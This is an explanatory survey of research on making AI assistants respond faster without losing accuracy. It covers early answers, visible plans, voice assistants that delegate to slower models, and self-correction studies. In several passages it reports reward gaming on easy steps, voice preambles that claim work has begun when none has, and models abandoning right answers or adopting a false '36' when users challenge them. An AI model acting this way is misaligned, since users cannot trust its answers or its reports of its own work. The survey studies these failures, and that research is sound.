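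This change alone barely affected accuracy. The larger model averaged 70.4% on five tests, against 70.3% when it thought first. When training also rewarded correct partial answers, the larger model's average rose to 74.3%, and the smaller model's rose from 42.0% to 50.1%. The reward had to depend on the final answer being right as well. When Xie and colleagues rewarded correct partial answers even when the final answer was wrong, the smaller model did worse than with no such reward, probably because it learned to collect points for easy steps.

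The smaller model averaged 44.9% over four tests when it gave partial answers along the way, but 33.1% when it gave them only after all the thinking. So stating a conclusion early can help the reasoning that follows, perhaps because later steps then have something definite to build on. But if the early conclusion is wrong, later steps can build on the error, and the user has already seen it.

### A plan before the answer

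In *PLANTAIN* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2025), the model thinks briefly, shows the user a numbered list of its planned steps, thinks again and then answers. If it has misunderstood the request, the user can object to the plan instead of waiting for a useless answer.

The training had three steps. A larger model first wrote fewer than 200 sample responses, mostly to programming tasks, with short stretches of thinking between an outline, the code and a set of tests. Liang and colleagues then trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate the samples. Finally they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and the training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The reward was

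r = f × (1 + c + h + u).

Here f is 1 if the response has all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise, c is the share of tests that the code passes, h is another model's rating of the outline from 0 to 1, and u is 1 if the response includes tests. Because f multiplies everything else, perfect code without a plan scores 0. Code that fails every test can still score 3 out of a possible 4 if it comes with a good outline and some tests. The reward therefore gives the model a strong incentive to follow the required order and a weaker one to write correct code.

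Liang and colleagues then added another language model as a judge, to play the user. The judge saw the request and the plan but not the hidden thinking, and either accepted or rejected the plan. If the judge rejected it, the model wrote a different one. The table gives the larger model's averages over tests of mathematics, programming, database queries and reading comprehension. The last column shows how much hidden thinking came before the first visible text under the shorter limit.

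| Method | Right at first attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | Right at first attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | Thinking before first visible text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, then answer | 59.0% | 63.5% | 1,538 |
| Plan, then answer | 61.6% | 64.5% | 520 |
| Plan, with a judge | 64.8% | 65.4% | 571 |

The paper's main results are a gain of about 6% in first-attempt success and a cut of over 60% in the time to the first response. At 100 tokens a second, the cut would shorten the wait from 15 seconds to about five, but the user would then see only the plan and still have to wait for the answer. The measured time ends when the plan appears, even if the judge then rejects the plan and the model discards it.

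The gain in accuracy depends heavily on the judge and on the length limit. The plan alone added 2.6 points, and the judge added the rest. Doubling the length limit shrank the full system's advantage from 5.8 points to 1.9, because the model that thinks first had often run out of tokens under the original limit. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the extra training, which the comparison model didn't have, and from practice on problems from the collections behind two of the four tests. The shorter wait and the chance to object are therefore stronger reasons to show a plan than better answers are.

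### Can people judge a plan?

The judge rejected about 22% of first plans, and it accepted the next attempt in about three fifths of those cases. A person may be worse than the judge at spotting a bad plan. One sample plan in the PLANTAIN paper answers a question about customers' energy use by linking a table of monthly consumption to a table of petrol stations through the station ID. The consumption table has no station ID column, so the plan can't work, and the final answer repeats the mistake. Someone who needs help writing a database query would probably not notice it.

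*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives more reason for doubt. In its experiment, 248 participants worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a payment. The agent wrote a plan, which about half of the participants could edit, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws, yet many participants trusted them. Group averages for how well trust matched the quality of the plan, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the good ones.

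Editing helped with one plan, which combined two payments in a single step. Without edits the agent never completed the task, and with them it succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases. On the three plans that were already perfect, editing lowered the average quality from 5 points to between 4.3 and 4.8. If people like these replaced PLANTAIN's judge, they would let some bad plans through and make some good ones worse, so the accuracy gained from the judge could be lost. A second plan might not help them either. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, refining a plan tended to raise people's trust without making them better at judging whether it was correct.

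People do have one advantage over the judge in that they know what they meant. The tests in both PLANTAIN and *Plan-Then-Execute* used clear tasks, so they provide little evidence about vague requests, where an early plan is likely to be most useful. ChatGPT already offers something similar. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, outlines its work at the start of longer and more complex requests, and users can redirect it while it works.

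### Thinking while the user types

A model normally does nothing between sending a message and receiving the next one. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), it spends that time preparing. It guesses two or three things the user might say next, and for each guess it writes out its reasoning and its next message. When the user's message arrives, a small program picks the closest guess.

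The model then checks how much of the prepared text still fits. It goes through the text token by token and keeps each token with probability

min(1, ℓ × p(token | real reply) / p(token | guessed reply)).

The two values of p are the probabilities the model gives the token after the real reply and after the guessed one, and ℓ sets how lenient the check is. Wang and colleagues set ℓ to 5. If a token had a probability of 0.8 after the guess but only 0.1 after the real reply, the model would keep it with probability 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 63%. At the first token that fails, the model discards the rest and continues thinking from there.

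In one simulated consultation, a patient had pain near the elbow, and the model asked whether lifting a hand with the palm down made it worse. Before the patient answered, the model had predicted a yes, inferred that this suggested tennis elbow, and worked out what to ask next. The patient did say yes, so all 113 prepared tokens were usable and the next question appeared almost immediately. Earlier in the same conversation, the model had predicted shoulder pain, but the patient pointed to the forearm. Only six prepared tokens were usable, and the model took 0.84 seconds to write a new response.

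Wang and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, and finding out which details are missing from a vague request. The results below are for Qwen3.6-27B, one of four models in the study.

| Task | Real reply among the guesses | Wait when thinking starts after the reply | Wait when thinking starts before it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions | 97.9% | 2.15 s | 1.03 s | 81.1% to 82.7% |
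| Diagnosis | 58.1% | 2.56 s | 1.43 s | 46.7% to 47.4% |
| Missing details | 35.8% | 3.04 s | 2.32 s | 83.0% to 83.7% |

Across all four models, accuracy stayed within two points of what they achieved by thinking after the reply. The time saved depended on how predictable the user was. When Wang and colleagues deliberately gave the model wrong guesses in 20 Questions, the average wait rose to 2.56 seconds, longer than with no preparation, but accuracy did not fall.

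These waits come from a simulation in which another language model played the user. The researchers calculated the time by assuming a typing speed for the user and an output of 100 tokens a second for the model. Real users who type quickly would leave the model less time to prepare. The method also uses more computing power, since the model throws away most of its guesses. After a first answer, it would often throw away all of them, because most users don't write again. The method is better suited to later in a conversation, when users are more likely to reply and, as Wang and colleagues found, the model can reuse more of its preparation.

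### Words, a plan or nothing visible

The three systems differ most in what happens when the early work is wrong. A bad opener is already part of the answer, so the cloud model has to correct it in front of the user. A bad plan is also visible, but it doesn't yet recommend anything, and the user can easily reject it. A bad guess about the user's next message never reaches the screen and only makes the wait slightly longer and uses some computing. This difference matters more than how often each kind of early work fails. The diagnosis model failed to predict the patient's reply in about 42% of cases without misleading any patient, whereas all of the 8.4% of eight-word openers that needed correction showed someone a false or confused statement.

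For the user who asks about the car wash, a micro model might start by mentioning the short distance and lean towards walking before the cloud model has taken into account that the car needs to be there. PLANTAIN might show a plan to compare the time and cost of walking and driving, and a user who reads it carefully could point out that the car has to be at the car wash. Proactive thinking would have nothing ready for the first question in a conversation, so this user would wait as long as with any other assistant that thinks first.

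## Voice assistants that talk while a second model works

Speech makes it harder to choose between a quick answer and a considered one. A long silence in a spoken conversation is awkward and may leave the user wondering whether the assistant understood the question, whereas someone reading a screen can look away while waiting. An assistant can also replace a wrong sentence on a screen, but after speaking one it can only add another. Many reasoning models need longer than the four-second limit that Maslych and colleagues found. Developers of voice assistants have therefore looked for things an assistant can say during the wait that it won't have to take back.

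### Filling the wait without answering

GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that OpenAI released to developers in May 2026, can begin with a "preamble", a short phrase such as "let me check that". It can also say what it is doing, with phrases like "checking your calendar", according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Unlike the openers that a micro language model writes on a watch, a preamble contains no part of the answer, so the assistant has nothing to withdraw if its first idea is wrong.

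Developers can also set how much GPT-Realtime-2 reasons, choosing "minimal", "low", "medium", "high" or "xhigh". The default is low, which keeps simple exchanges quick. OpenAI reports that the model scored 15.2% higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on a test of reasoning about audio when set to high, and 13.8% higher on a test of following spoken instructions when set to xhigh. Developers who keep the default will probably see smaller gains.

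A preamble can still mislead the user about what the assistant is doing. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide to a newer voice model, warns developers that a phrase like "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has begun.

Filler saves time only if the work is already running while the assistant speaks, and it can even delay that work. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested six voice systems on tasks that required tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a flight search. One system, Ultravox, put filler before the substance in 88% of its responses. It started speaking an average of 3.9 seconds after the user finished but made its first tool call only after 6.0 seconds, later than any other system. It also talked over users in 47.9% of cases, once with an unrelated promise to update the user's passport number.

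### Reasoning out loud

An assistant can fill the wait with remarks about the problem instead of stock phrases. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a main model reasons in text while a much smaller one turns selected points of that reasoning into single spoken sentences. The first remark comes before any reasoning and acknowledges the task. If a remark ends while the main model is still reasoning, the system produces another. When the reasoning ends, the system finishes the current remark, cancels any it has not started and gives the answer.

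The table shows results on spoken mathematics questions, with the reasoning models writing 40 tokens a second. The "added delay" is the time the user spends listening to remarks after the answer is ready.

| Method | Right, one-step questions | Right, multi-step questions | Silence while reasoning | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 86.0% | 63.0% | none | none |
| Reason silently, then answer | 91.3% | 85.6% | 12.82 s | none |
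| Reason aloud, without the timing rules | 90.7% | 84.5% | 1.03 s | 19.92 s |
| Reason aloud, with the timing rules | 91.6% | 83.6% | 0.36 s | 4.34 s |

Thinking aloud removed nearly all of the silence and kept most of the accuracy gained from reasoning, with an average of 87.6% against 88.5% for silent reasoning. But if the reasoning takes about 13 seconds either way, the remarks delay the answer to about 17 seconds. The delay is proportionally longer with a faster model. At 160 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take a little over three seconds, but the remarks added 5.66 seconds, so the user would wait more than twice as long as with a silent model.

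Listeners liked the remarks anyway. Ao and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 pairs of recordings, and the judges preferred the think-aloud version in 85.3% of cases. The other version was silence followed by the answer, so the result doesn't show that remarks about the problem work better than a filler phrase like "let me check that".

Unlike most stock phrases, remarks about the problem can also be wrong. The system adds each remark to the reasoning before writing the answer, so that the answer fits what the user has already heard. To make the training examples, Ao and colleagues showed another model the final answer and told it to write remarks that didn't contradict it. They then had that model reword the answer to follow smoothly from the remarks. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to withdraw a false remark. The accuracy figures suggest that early remarks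 seldom make the answer wrong, but they don't measure how often a right answer followed a wrong remark.

Hearing the reasoning may let a user catch a mistake early. Ao and colleagues illustrate this possible future use with a problem about a leaking boat that is 64 seconds from shore. The system says the distance must be 64 feet, the user points out that the figure is in seconds, and the system then correctly works out that the boat takes on 16 litres of water. The researchers did not build or test the part that would let a user interrupt.

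### A fast voice and a slower model behind it

A developer can also use one model for the conversation and another for the hard thinking. This split goes back to Talker-Reasoner, a 2024 proposal from Google DeepMind in which a fast "Talker" converses with the user while a slower "Reasoner" plans and uses tools.

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice mode since July 2026. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. Earlier voice systems used a small program to detect when the user had finished speaking. If the program signaled too early, it cut the user off, and if it signaled too late, the reply felt slow (Uberti and Malkani, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, 2026). GPT-Live's voice model decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes questions that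 need a web search or deeper reasoning to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking while that model works (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

Since September, developers have been able to build products on GPT-Live-1 and choose the model behind it. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a light model for scheduling or order updates and a stronger one for complex customer problems. The same page reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a test of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. OpenAI has since published a safety report for GPT-Live-1.1, listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

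GPT-Live responds quickly, but OpenAI does not want it to give quick answers to hard questions. The prompting guide tells developers to instruct the voice model not to guess a result while it waits, and to state a price or confirm a booking only after the second model has replied. This avoids most deferred corrections if the voice model recognizes which questions are hard. If it doesn't, it answers without the second model checking. The car wash question is short and sounds like small talk, so a voice model could easily answer it without consulting the second model.

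The voice model can fill some of the wait with conversation, but Uberti and Malkani write that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", so OpenAI also shortened the wait. When a voice session begins, the system loads the conversation into the reasoning model, before the user has asked for anything that needs that model. ChatGPT also shows a written transcript. Unlike the audio, the newest message in the transcript can be revised as more speech arrives, including its text, timing and speaker.

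### When the user changes the request mid-sentence

People often correct themselves as they speak, and a system that starts work early may act on the first version. Lin and colleagues tested this with 100 recordings of 12 people, made mostly with ordinary built-in microphones. The speakers hesitated, paused and restarted naturally, and 21 of the scenarios included a change of mind, such as choosing a different destination. The simulated tools returned fixed results at once, so any delay came from the voice system. To pass, a system had to call exactly the right tools with every detail correct.

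GPT-Realtime in the table is version 1.5, which is older than GPT-Realtime-2. The "chain" is a speech recognizer, a text model and a speech generator working one after another.

| System | Rate of tool calls before the user finished | Passed, all recordings | Passed, self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 60% | 58.8% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 54% | 35.3% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 49% | 47.1% |
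| Ultravox | 23.2% | 41% | 35.3% |
| Grok | 41.6% | 43% | 29.4% |
| Chain of three models | not given | 45% | 17.6% |

The systems that called tools early tended to do worse on self-corrections. But only five systems have a figure for early calls, they differ in many other ways, and a single recording changes a self-correction score by five or six points. One recording that Lin and colleagues examined closely is better evidence of the cause. The user asked about flights to Rome on June 1, then changed this to Milan on June 3 before finishing. Gemini Live 3.1 had searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the user stopped speaking, and it never updated the search.

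The chain also searched for Rome, although it waited until the user had finished speaking. Its speech recognizer had finalized the transcript before the user made the correction, so the text model never received the word "Milan". Delaying the tool call is therefore not enough if an earlier part of the system has already finalized the request. GPT-Realtime was the only system to get everything right, and it made its first tool call 2.55 seconds after the user finished.

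Starting early does save time when the user doesn't change the request. On a request with three clear parts and no corrections, Gemini Live 3.1 and GPT-Realtime both got everything right, but Gemini finished in 3.9 seconds and GPT-Realtime took 9.2. A system could keep much of this advantage by starting a search early and repeating it if the request changes. That works for searches, because discarding the results does no harm, but not for purchases.

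### How Jarvis keeps background work current

While a second model works in the background, the user may have minutes to change the request. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that coordinates the two models. In one recorded session, a user planning a game night asks for a browser game, a weather report and two news headlines, then changes the game three times. The user also asks for a snack plan and later sets a budget of sixty dollars for the evening. To act on "make it sixty dollars", the system has to recognize that the user means the snacks, not the game.

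Jarvis first uses a component called the gate to decide which model, if any, should respond. Each second, the gate computes the probability of three actions: keep listening, let the fast voice model answer, or delegate to the slow model. Jarvis answers or delegates only if that action has a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise keeps listening. This makes it less likely to reply when a user pauses halfway through a request. In a test of 164 cases, the gate made the right first choice at the right time in 162.

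When the gate delegates a request, a small decision model estimates how the request affects the tasks already running. Ordinary code gives this model a list of options, such as changing version 1 of the snack plan or version 3 of the game, and the model assigns a probability to each. The code carries out the most likely option only if its probability is at least 0.8. Otherwise, a background worker, which is a copy of the slow model with tools, replies to the user with an answer or a question, and the existing tasks don't change.

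Every change to a task creates a new version and retires the old one. If a worker finishes version 2 of the game after the user has asked for version 3, the code discards the result before the voice model can present it. The code also checks for changes before a worker acts. If the user has corrected an order number since the worker made its plan, the worker has to plan again.

Wang and colleagues tested these checks with 80 scripts in which the user changes or cancels a request, switches to another task or interrupts an answer. They ran each script three times. With every check in place, all 240 runs went as they should. Without the check on finished results, outdated speech reached the user in 72 runs. Without the check on plans, the system also carried out outdated actions in 72 runs. The scripts supplied the correct interpretation of each remark, so this experiment tested only the checks.

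A separate test of the decision model showed that speed matters a great deal, because even a correct decision to cancel a task is of little use once the work is done. The decision model typically took 0.30 seconds per request, while two general language models given the same options took 1.57 and 3.14 seconds. Across 224 replays where the user had changed or cancelled a task, the decision model stopped the old work before it finished in 150 cases, compared with 77 and 9 for the general models.

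### What the sixfold gain measures

In the Jarvis paper's main result, Jarvis completed the task in 192 of 278 simulated customer service calls to an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Qwen Audio Agent, an existing system that also tracks tasks and playback, completed it in 29. Wang and colleagues gave both systems the same voice model, the same slow model and the same way of passing requests to it, so the systems differed only in the software that coordinates these parts.

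The gain was much smaller with the other two voice models that Wang and colleagues tried. The total rose from 29 to 38 with one and from 2 to 33 with the other. In both cases Jarvis completed 23 airline tasks and 6 shop tasks, the same numbers as Qwen Audio Agent with the first voice model, plus a few telecom tasks. Qwen Audio Agent completed none of the tasks that required a change to the company's database, so these 29 may be the ones that require no change. Jarvis made large numbers of database changes correctly only with the voice model for which the gate had been trained. The sixfold gain therefore seems to depend on using the gate with that model.

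The gain also has little to do with outdated requests. Wang and colleagues note that callers in tests like this rarely change a request while the system is working on it, and they attribute the gain partly to Jarvis losing fewer requests. On the recordings from *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Jarvis responded audibly in 97 of 100 cases, compared with 68 for Qwen Audio Agent. It passed 64.7% of the self-corrections in those recordings, against 58.8% for GPT-Realtime, a difference of about one recording. The 80 scripts are much better evidence that Jarvis's checks stop outdated work.

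### What the user has actually heard

A finished answer may never reach the user. In 22 of Lin and colleagues' 100 recordings, Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply, though it had called tools in about 19 of those. Jarvis records an answer as delivered only when the user's device reports that it has played the whole answer without interruption. When Wang and colleagues removed this rule, the system recorded a delivery in 36 of the 240 scripted runs although the user had not heard the full answer. In a guide for developers who use GPT-Live, OpenAI warns that a completed result does not mean the user heard it, and that interrupting the speech does not stop the background work.

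If a user talks over a deferred correction such as "actually, you should drive", the exposure window is still open, even though the assistant has sent the correction. Jarvis keeps an interrupted answer so that the user can ask for it again. That is enough for a weather report, but a user who missed a correction has no reason to ask for it, so the assistant would need to repeat it unprompted.

Voice models generate speech much faster than a loudspeaker plays it, so the model's record of the conversation can include words the user hasn't heard yet. *PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to book 10am and then generates a change to 2pm. If the user agrees before the change has played, the assistant may book 2pm.

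In PACE, the user's device continually reports how much speech it has played. When the user interrupts, the system discards the unplayed speech. It then gives the model up to five seconds of the speech the user heard, a recorded sentence explaining that the user heard this, and the user's new words, in that order. In 108 tests, a user interrupted a spoken list with a request such as "tell me more about this one". The assistant picked the right item 96.3% of the time with PACE, and 25.0% of the time when it only stopped talking. In a third of the tests, the user asked for the next item, and the language model that graded the answers could not always tell which item that was. All the tests used lists, so they did not cover the booking example.

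Developers have less control over this with GPT-Live. According to LiveKit, a company whose software connects voice models to apps, an app can stop the sound but can't cancel or shorten the model's response, so the model keeps talking until it stops by itself. The model could then treat a correction as given when the user heard none of it. Even complete playback doesn't prove that the user heard the correction, since they may have been talking to someone else.

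Spoken advice can also go out of date while it is playing. A version of Jarvis that watches video games may advise a player to attack because a teammate is alive, but the teammate may die before the advice ends. In one test, Wang and colleagues let the evidence for an answer expire partway through the speech. The user heard 9.9 seconds of outdated speech without a check during playback, but the sound stopped almost instantly when the check was added. Even with the check, the player would have heard the beginning of the advice and might already be attacking, so the assistant would also have to say that the advice no longer holds.

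## Asking a model to check an answer it has already given

An assistant that answers at once can correct itself later only if something makes it look at the answer again. Developers can run a check after each quick answer, or the user can ask "Are you sure?" Often the model has only the question and its own answer to work from. Researchers call revision under these conditions intrinsic self-correction.

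A check's repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that it corrects, and its damage rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. Because most first answers are right, even a low damage rate can cancel out a high repair rate. If 90 of 100 first answers are right and a check corrects half of the other ten, it gains five right answers. But if it also makes one in 18 of the right answers wrong, it loses five, and the total stays at 90.

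### Early tests, in which checking lowered accuracy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. They repeated the review and new answer to see whether a second round helped. For the last column of the table, they instead compared each answer with the known solution and let the model revise it only if it was wrong.

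| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the models had to decide for themselves whether to change an answer, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-4 answered 200 questions per test, so its smallest drop amounts to only four or five questions. But GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy on both tests.

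Some earlier papers reported large gains from self-correction, and the last column shows where those gains came from. The earlier experiments also used the known solutions to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could never become wrong. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise the score. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that guessed twice among the remaining four would repair half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and add about 12 points, close to the 13.9 points that GPT-3.5 gained. An assistant in everyday use has no known solutions to check against, so it can change a right answer to a wrong one.

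Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The request for a review may also have pushed them towards finding fault. One prompt, which included the instruction to "find problems with your answer", led GPT-3.5 to correct its total from $18 to $24 on a question about party gift bags. The same prompt led it to report a mistake in its calculation of the cost of a month's yogurt, although its answer of $75 was correct.

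Neutral wording reduced accuracy less in some cases. Llama 2 answered 62% of the school mathematics questions correctly at first. After one review, its accuracy fell to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. No wording that Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy.

In another earlier experiment, self-correction appeared to help because the first instruction was unclear. The model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the later feedback made clear that it had to use them all. Self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first instruction, the model used 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

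A model can also use extra time to solve the problem again from scratch. Huang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized each other's answers to school mathematics questions. After two rounds and nine responses in total, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%, against 76.7% for a single answer. So after sending a quick answer, an assistant may do better to solve the problem several more times and compare the results with that answer than to reread it for faults.

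On the mathematics questions in these experiments, the prompt had already asked the models to explain their reasoning in the first answer, so the review gave them little new to do. This was a harder test of self-correction than reviewing a quick answer, which has little reasoning behind it and so leaves more room for improvement.

Later work supported the general conclusion. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no study in which models had successfully corrected themselves using feedback from a prompted language model, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. A task suits self-correction if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The car wash question is arguably such a task, since checking the answer only requires working out where the car will be once the user has walked there.

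Outside feedback makes correction much easier. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models fixed their code after seeing the results of running it, and others in which models checked answers with a search engine or calculator. An assistant can often run such a check while the user reads the quick answer. It may also receive new evidence later, such as a patient's test results. Revising an answer based on that evidence is not intrinsic self-correction.

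### The same error in the model's answer and the user's message

When a model overlooks its own mistake, it may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the model's own reply, for example "The answer is 3" after the question what 1 + 1 is, and the model can continue writing from there. In the other, the user's message contains the error and the model responds to it. Tsui defines the model's blind spot as

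1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. So these models often had the knowledge they needed.

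Tsui traces the problem to chat models' training examples, which are mostly polished answers without mistakes. In the ordinary collections Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might mark a correction. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

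Tsui got even better results with a much simpler method, adding the word "Wait" after the planted error and letting the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. The table shows accuracy after an error in the model's own reply, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reasoning version: R1) | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
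| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's. They had practiced changing course halfway through a response a great deal in training. Adding a single word gave most of the ordinary models in the table nearly the same ability.

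Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The same error produced a somewhat different internal state depending on whether it was in the model's reply or the user's message. When Tsui shifted the state towards the one produced by an error in the user's message, the models generally corrected more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work differently. This suggests that developers have at least two separate ways to get a model to reconsider.

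The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui planted. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these. A planted error is often one the model would not have made, so the model can probably recognize it. When the error is the model's own, the gap in knowledge that caused it may also prevent the model from finding it. If a model's quick answer were just presented to it as someone else's work, the model would therefore probably find only a small share of its mistakes.

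Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results for "Wait" measure how often a model corrects wrong answers, but not how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. An assistant that doesn't know which of its answers are wrong would have to add "Wait" to the right ones too, and might make some of them wrong. In Vitenko's experiment, a reasoning model made to doubt itself more wrote much longer outputs without becoming more accurate, which is a reason to expect some right answers to be lost this way.

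### Moving the check to a fresh session

Song's study tested whether a model reviews its work better without the conversation that produced it. A fresh session leaves out the model's earlier reasoning and the fact that it wrote the work, so the model has less reason to defend the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts in total, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

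| What the reviewing model saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Song combined the two measures into one score and found that a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, although these two sets of reviews also differed in language. The fresh session did not clearly beat a single review in the same session. The first version of the paper had reported that it did, but Song later excluded one of the three runs of single reviews. In that run, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the program that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that the model had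 produced them. Without that run, the fresh session scored 28.6 and the single review scored 27.1, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Repeating a review in the same conversation is therefore probably a poor use of time. In Song's data, the second pass was less precise than a single review and found no more errors.

A fresh session has a practical advantage for deferred corrections, because it can run in the background while the user reads the quick answer. But all four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, and at least two thirds of the problems they reported did not match a planted error. Some of those may have been real faults that Song hadn't planted. Still, if an assistant sent a correction every time a review reported a problem, many of its corrections would be unnecessary or wrong. It would do better to respond to a report by working on the question again,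 and write to the user only if the new answer differs.

### Asking "Are you sure?" about right and wrong answers

The user can also set off a check, and in that case the model has to work out whether the challenge is justified. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 simple mathematics problems with a solution and 2,600 without one. They then challenged every answer in three ways, whether it was right or wrong:

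- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that" the model's answer "is correct?"
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The researchers chose 36 because it was believable but not the right answer to any of the problems. The table gives results for the problems that have a solution, and its ranges cover the different challenges.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
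| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

DeepSeek's model repaired far more wrong answers than GPT-4o or Claude, but its accuracy still fell, because it had few wrong answers to begin with and lost many right ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would get about 950 right at first. After "Are you sure?", it would repair a little over 30 of the 50 wrong answers and lose about 410 of the right ones, so its accuracy would fall from 95% to about 57%. The true loss may be smaller, because Lachenmaier and colleagues counted a reply as right only if it gave the right number in a set format, so a reply that stood by a right answer without repeating it would count as a loss.

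Tsui tested the same DeepSeek model and found almost no blind spot on two of three question sets and a small one on the third. The model is among the best at self-correction when the test includes only wrong answers, but it seems to change its answers too easily when the test also includes right ones. A test restricted to wrong answers can't distinguish a model that detects its errors from one that changes any answer the user questions.

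GPT-4o, by contrast, kept nearly all its right answers when challenged, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong ones. Claude corrected more of its wrong answers, though its figures for these come from only about 50 problems. Overall, the challenges did slightly more harm than good for both models. In 1,000 problems, Claude would lose 17 to 20 right answers and correct two to five wrong ones.

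On the problems without a solution, the right response was to say so or leave the unknown quantity in the answer. In one, the question was how many crayons there were in 16 rows of −6, and Claude wrongly answered −96. Four of the models got only 40% to 45% of these problems right at first, and DeepSeek's model got 18%. This left many more wrong answers to correct, so a challenge could help more. DeepSeek's model corrected about half of its wrong answers when challenged.

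Claude corrected between 34% and 46% of its wrong answers to these problems after the two neutral challenges, but only 13% when the user suggested 36. It answered 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 problems. The suggestion had little effect on Claude's right answers to the problems with a solution, so Claude seems to have been more likely to accept a false suggestion when it had no calculation to rely on. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt 36 on either kind of problem.

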